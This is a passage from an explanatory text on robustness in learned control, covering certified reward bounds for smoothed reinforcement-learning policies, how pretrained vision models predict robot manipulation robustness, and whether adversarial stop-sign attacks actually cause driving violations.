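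Earlier methods tried to certify every action separately. If every action is certain to stay the same, the result of the run will too, but one uncertified action makes the guarantee useless. Requiring every action to stay the same is also stricter than necessary. In the video game Pong, for example, a wrong move matters much more when the ball is near the paddle than when it is far away.

Kumar and colleagues instead certify the outcome of the whole run. Their proof has three steps:

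1. An attacker who acts partly at random can do no more damage than the best attacker who follows a fixed rule.
2. The worst case for any such rule is no worse than the worst case for an attacker who spends the entire budget on a single number in the first observation.
3. That simple attack moves a Gaussian distribution by a fixed amount, so the original formula applies.

The formula therefore survives with new meanings. The probability p now refers to the success of a run in which the policy receives noisy observations throughout, and B covers all the perturbations in the run:

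B = √(Σₜ ‖εₜ‖²)

where εₜ is the perturbation at step t. Success can be any yes-or-no outcome, such as finishing without a collision. If 99% of noisy runs are free of collisions and B equals σ, at least 91% will be under any attack of that size. The collision rate could still rise from 1% to 9%.

The guarantee also weakens as the run gets longer, because an attacker who makes the same small change at every step has a larger total budget, and the certificate covers less of it. An attacker who spreads a budget of σ evenly over 100 steps can change each observation by 0.1σ, but over 10,000 steps by only 0.01σ.

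The experiments used two classic control tasks and two Atari games. In balancing a pole on a cart and in a single round of Pong, the smoothed policy was certified to earn more reward under any attack than an undefended policy earned under the researchers' own attack. A round of Pong lasts about 100 steps, and the researchers report that the certificates do not scale with the length of a full game. An attack on the smoothed policies did much less damage than the certificates allowed for, but the researchers could not tell whether the certificates were too pessimistic or the attack was too weak.

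More noise makes a certificate stronger but also hides information that the policy needs. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that increasing the noise level σ improved robustness up to a point, after which more noise reduced the reward.

A certificate of this kind compares a policy's runs under attack with its own runs without one, so it does not show that the policy uses the right cues. If a copying policy fails to brake in every ordinary run, its p is zero, and the certificate guarantees nothing. If the policy succeeds because a misleading cue happens to be reliable in the test environment, it can receive a strong certificate, but the guarantee does not cover what happens when the cue changes.

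### Choosing a pretrained vision model

Many robot policies start from a vision model trained by others, and developers often compare these models by their scores on image benchmarks. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) tested whether those scores predict how well a robot handles visual changes.

The researchers took 15 pretrained models, kept their weights fixed, and trained a small network on top of each to imitate an expert on ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave or hammering a nail. They trained 60 policies per model, one for each combination of task, camera angle (two) and random seed (three). They then changed the lighting or the textures, or added up to nine irrelevant objects, and measured the policies' success without further training.

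Models designed for robot manipulation did well in familiar conditions but lost their advantage when the scene changed. The best of them then ranked seventh, and the success rate of one fell from 39.9% to 6.6%. Performance in familiar conditions was therefore an unreliable guide to performance in changed scenes.

The researchers compared four possible predictors of success in the changed scenes.

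| Predictor | What it measures | Vision transformers | ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar success | Success rate in the training environment | Positive, with large exceptions | Positive, with exceptions |
| ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the model's features | Poor predictor | – |
| Shape bias | How often the model classifies by shape instead of texture | Little correlation | Strong correlation |
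| Segmentation score | How well the model's attention outlines objects | Strong correlation | Not applicable |

The segmentation score is the Jaccard index, the area where the model's attention overlaps the object divided by the total area they cover together. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or one-third. Calculating the score requires no extra training.

A vision model's attention plausibly affects whether a policy relies on shortcuts. If the attention separates objects from their surroundings, the policy can use this to ignore the background, but a model that attends to everything may pass on irrelevant cues. In one example, the attention of a model called MVP shifted to a box of sugar unrelated to the task. Models with higher segmentation scores also kept the highest success rates as the number of irrelevant objects grew.

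Burns and colleagues tested the predictors on different sets of models. They had no ImageNet classifiers for five of the models, including three vision transformers, so they left those five out when testing ImageNet accuracy and shape bias, but they could include the transformers when testing segmentation. Some of the difference between the predictors could therefore come from the models tested.

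A small test on a real two-armed robot gave results consistent with those from simulation. The policy was trained on 50 demonstrations of picking up a screwdriver, then tested with the lighting and the screwdriver's position changed. It succeeded in 4 of 10 trials when it started from MoCo-v3, a general vision model with a high segmentation score, and in none of 10 when it started from MVP. A gap this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, and the two models differ in more than their segmentation scores. Like most robot-arm studies, this one measured success but not unsafe contact.

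### From a fooled detector to a traffic violation

The same problem arises when researchers attack one component of a vehicle and measure only that component's errors. Earlier studies of attacks that prevent a detector from recognising stop signs had mostly reported how often the detector missed the sign in individual frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) instead tested representative attacks on a complete driving system, with object tracking, planning and closed-loop control. The most effective attack fooled the detector more than 70% of the time on average, but none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at speeds common on roads with those signs.

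A detector that misses a sign in most frames can still find it, because an approaching car has many chances to detect it. If the detector misses the sign in 70% of frames and the errors are independent, the chance of missing it ten times in a row is about 3%. Real errors are not independent, so the true chance would be higher. A tracker can retain the sign after only a few detections.

The calculation does not apply to every policy. An end-to-end network may have no tracker to store a detected sign, and a policy that copies its previous action may keep driving after a single missed frame. The attacks also targeted the detector, and one designed against the whole vehicle could do more harm. A component's error rate can therefore overstate or understate the danger to the vehicle, much as an open-loop score can be a misleading measure of a planner.
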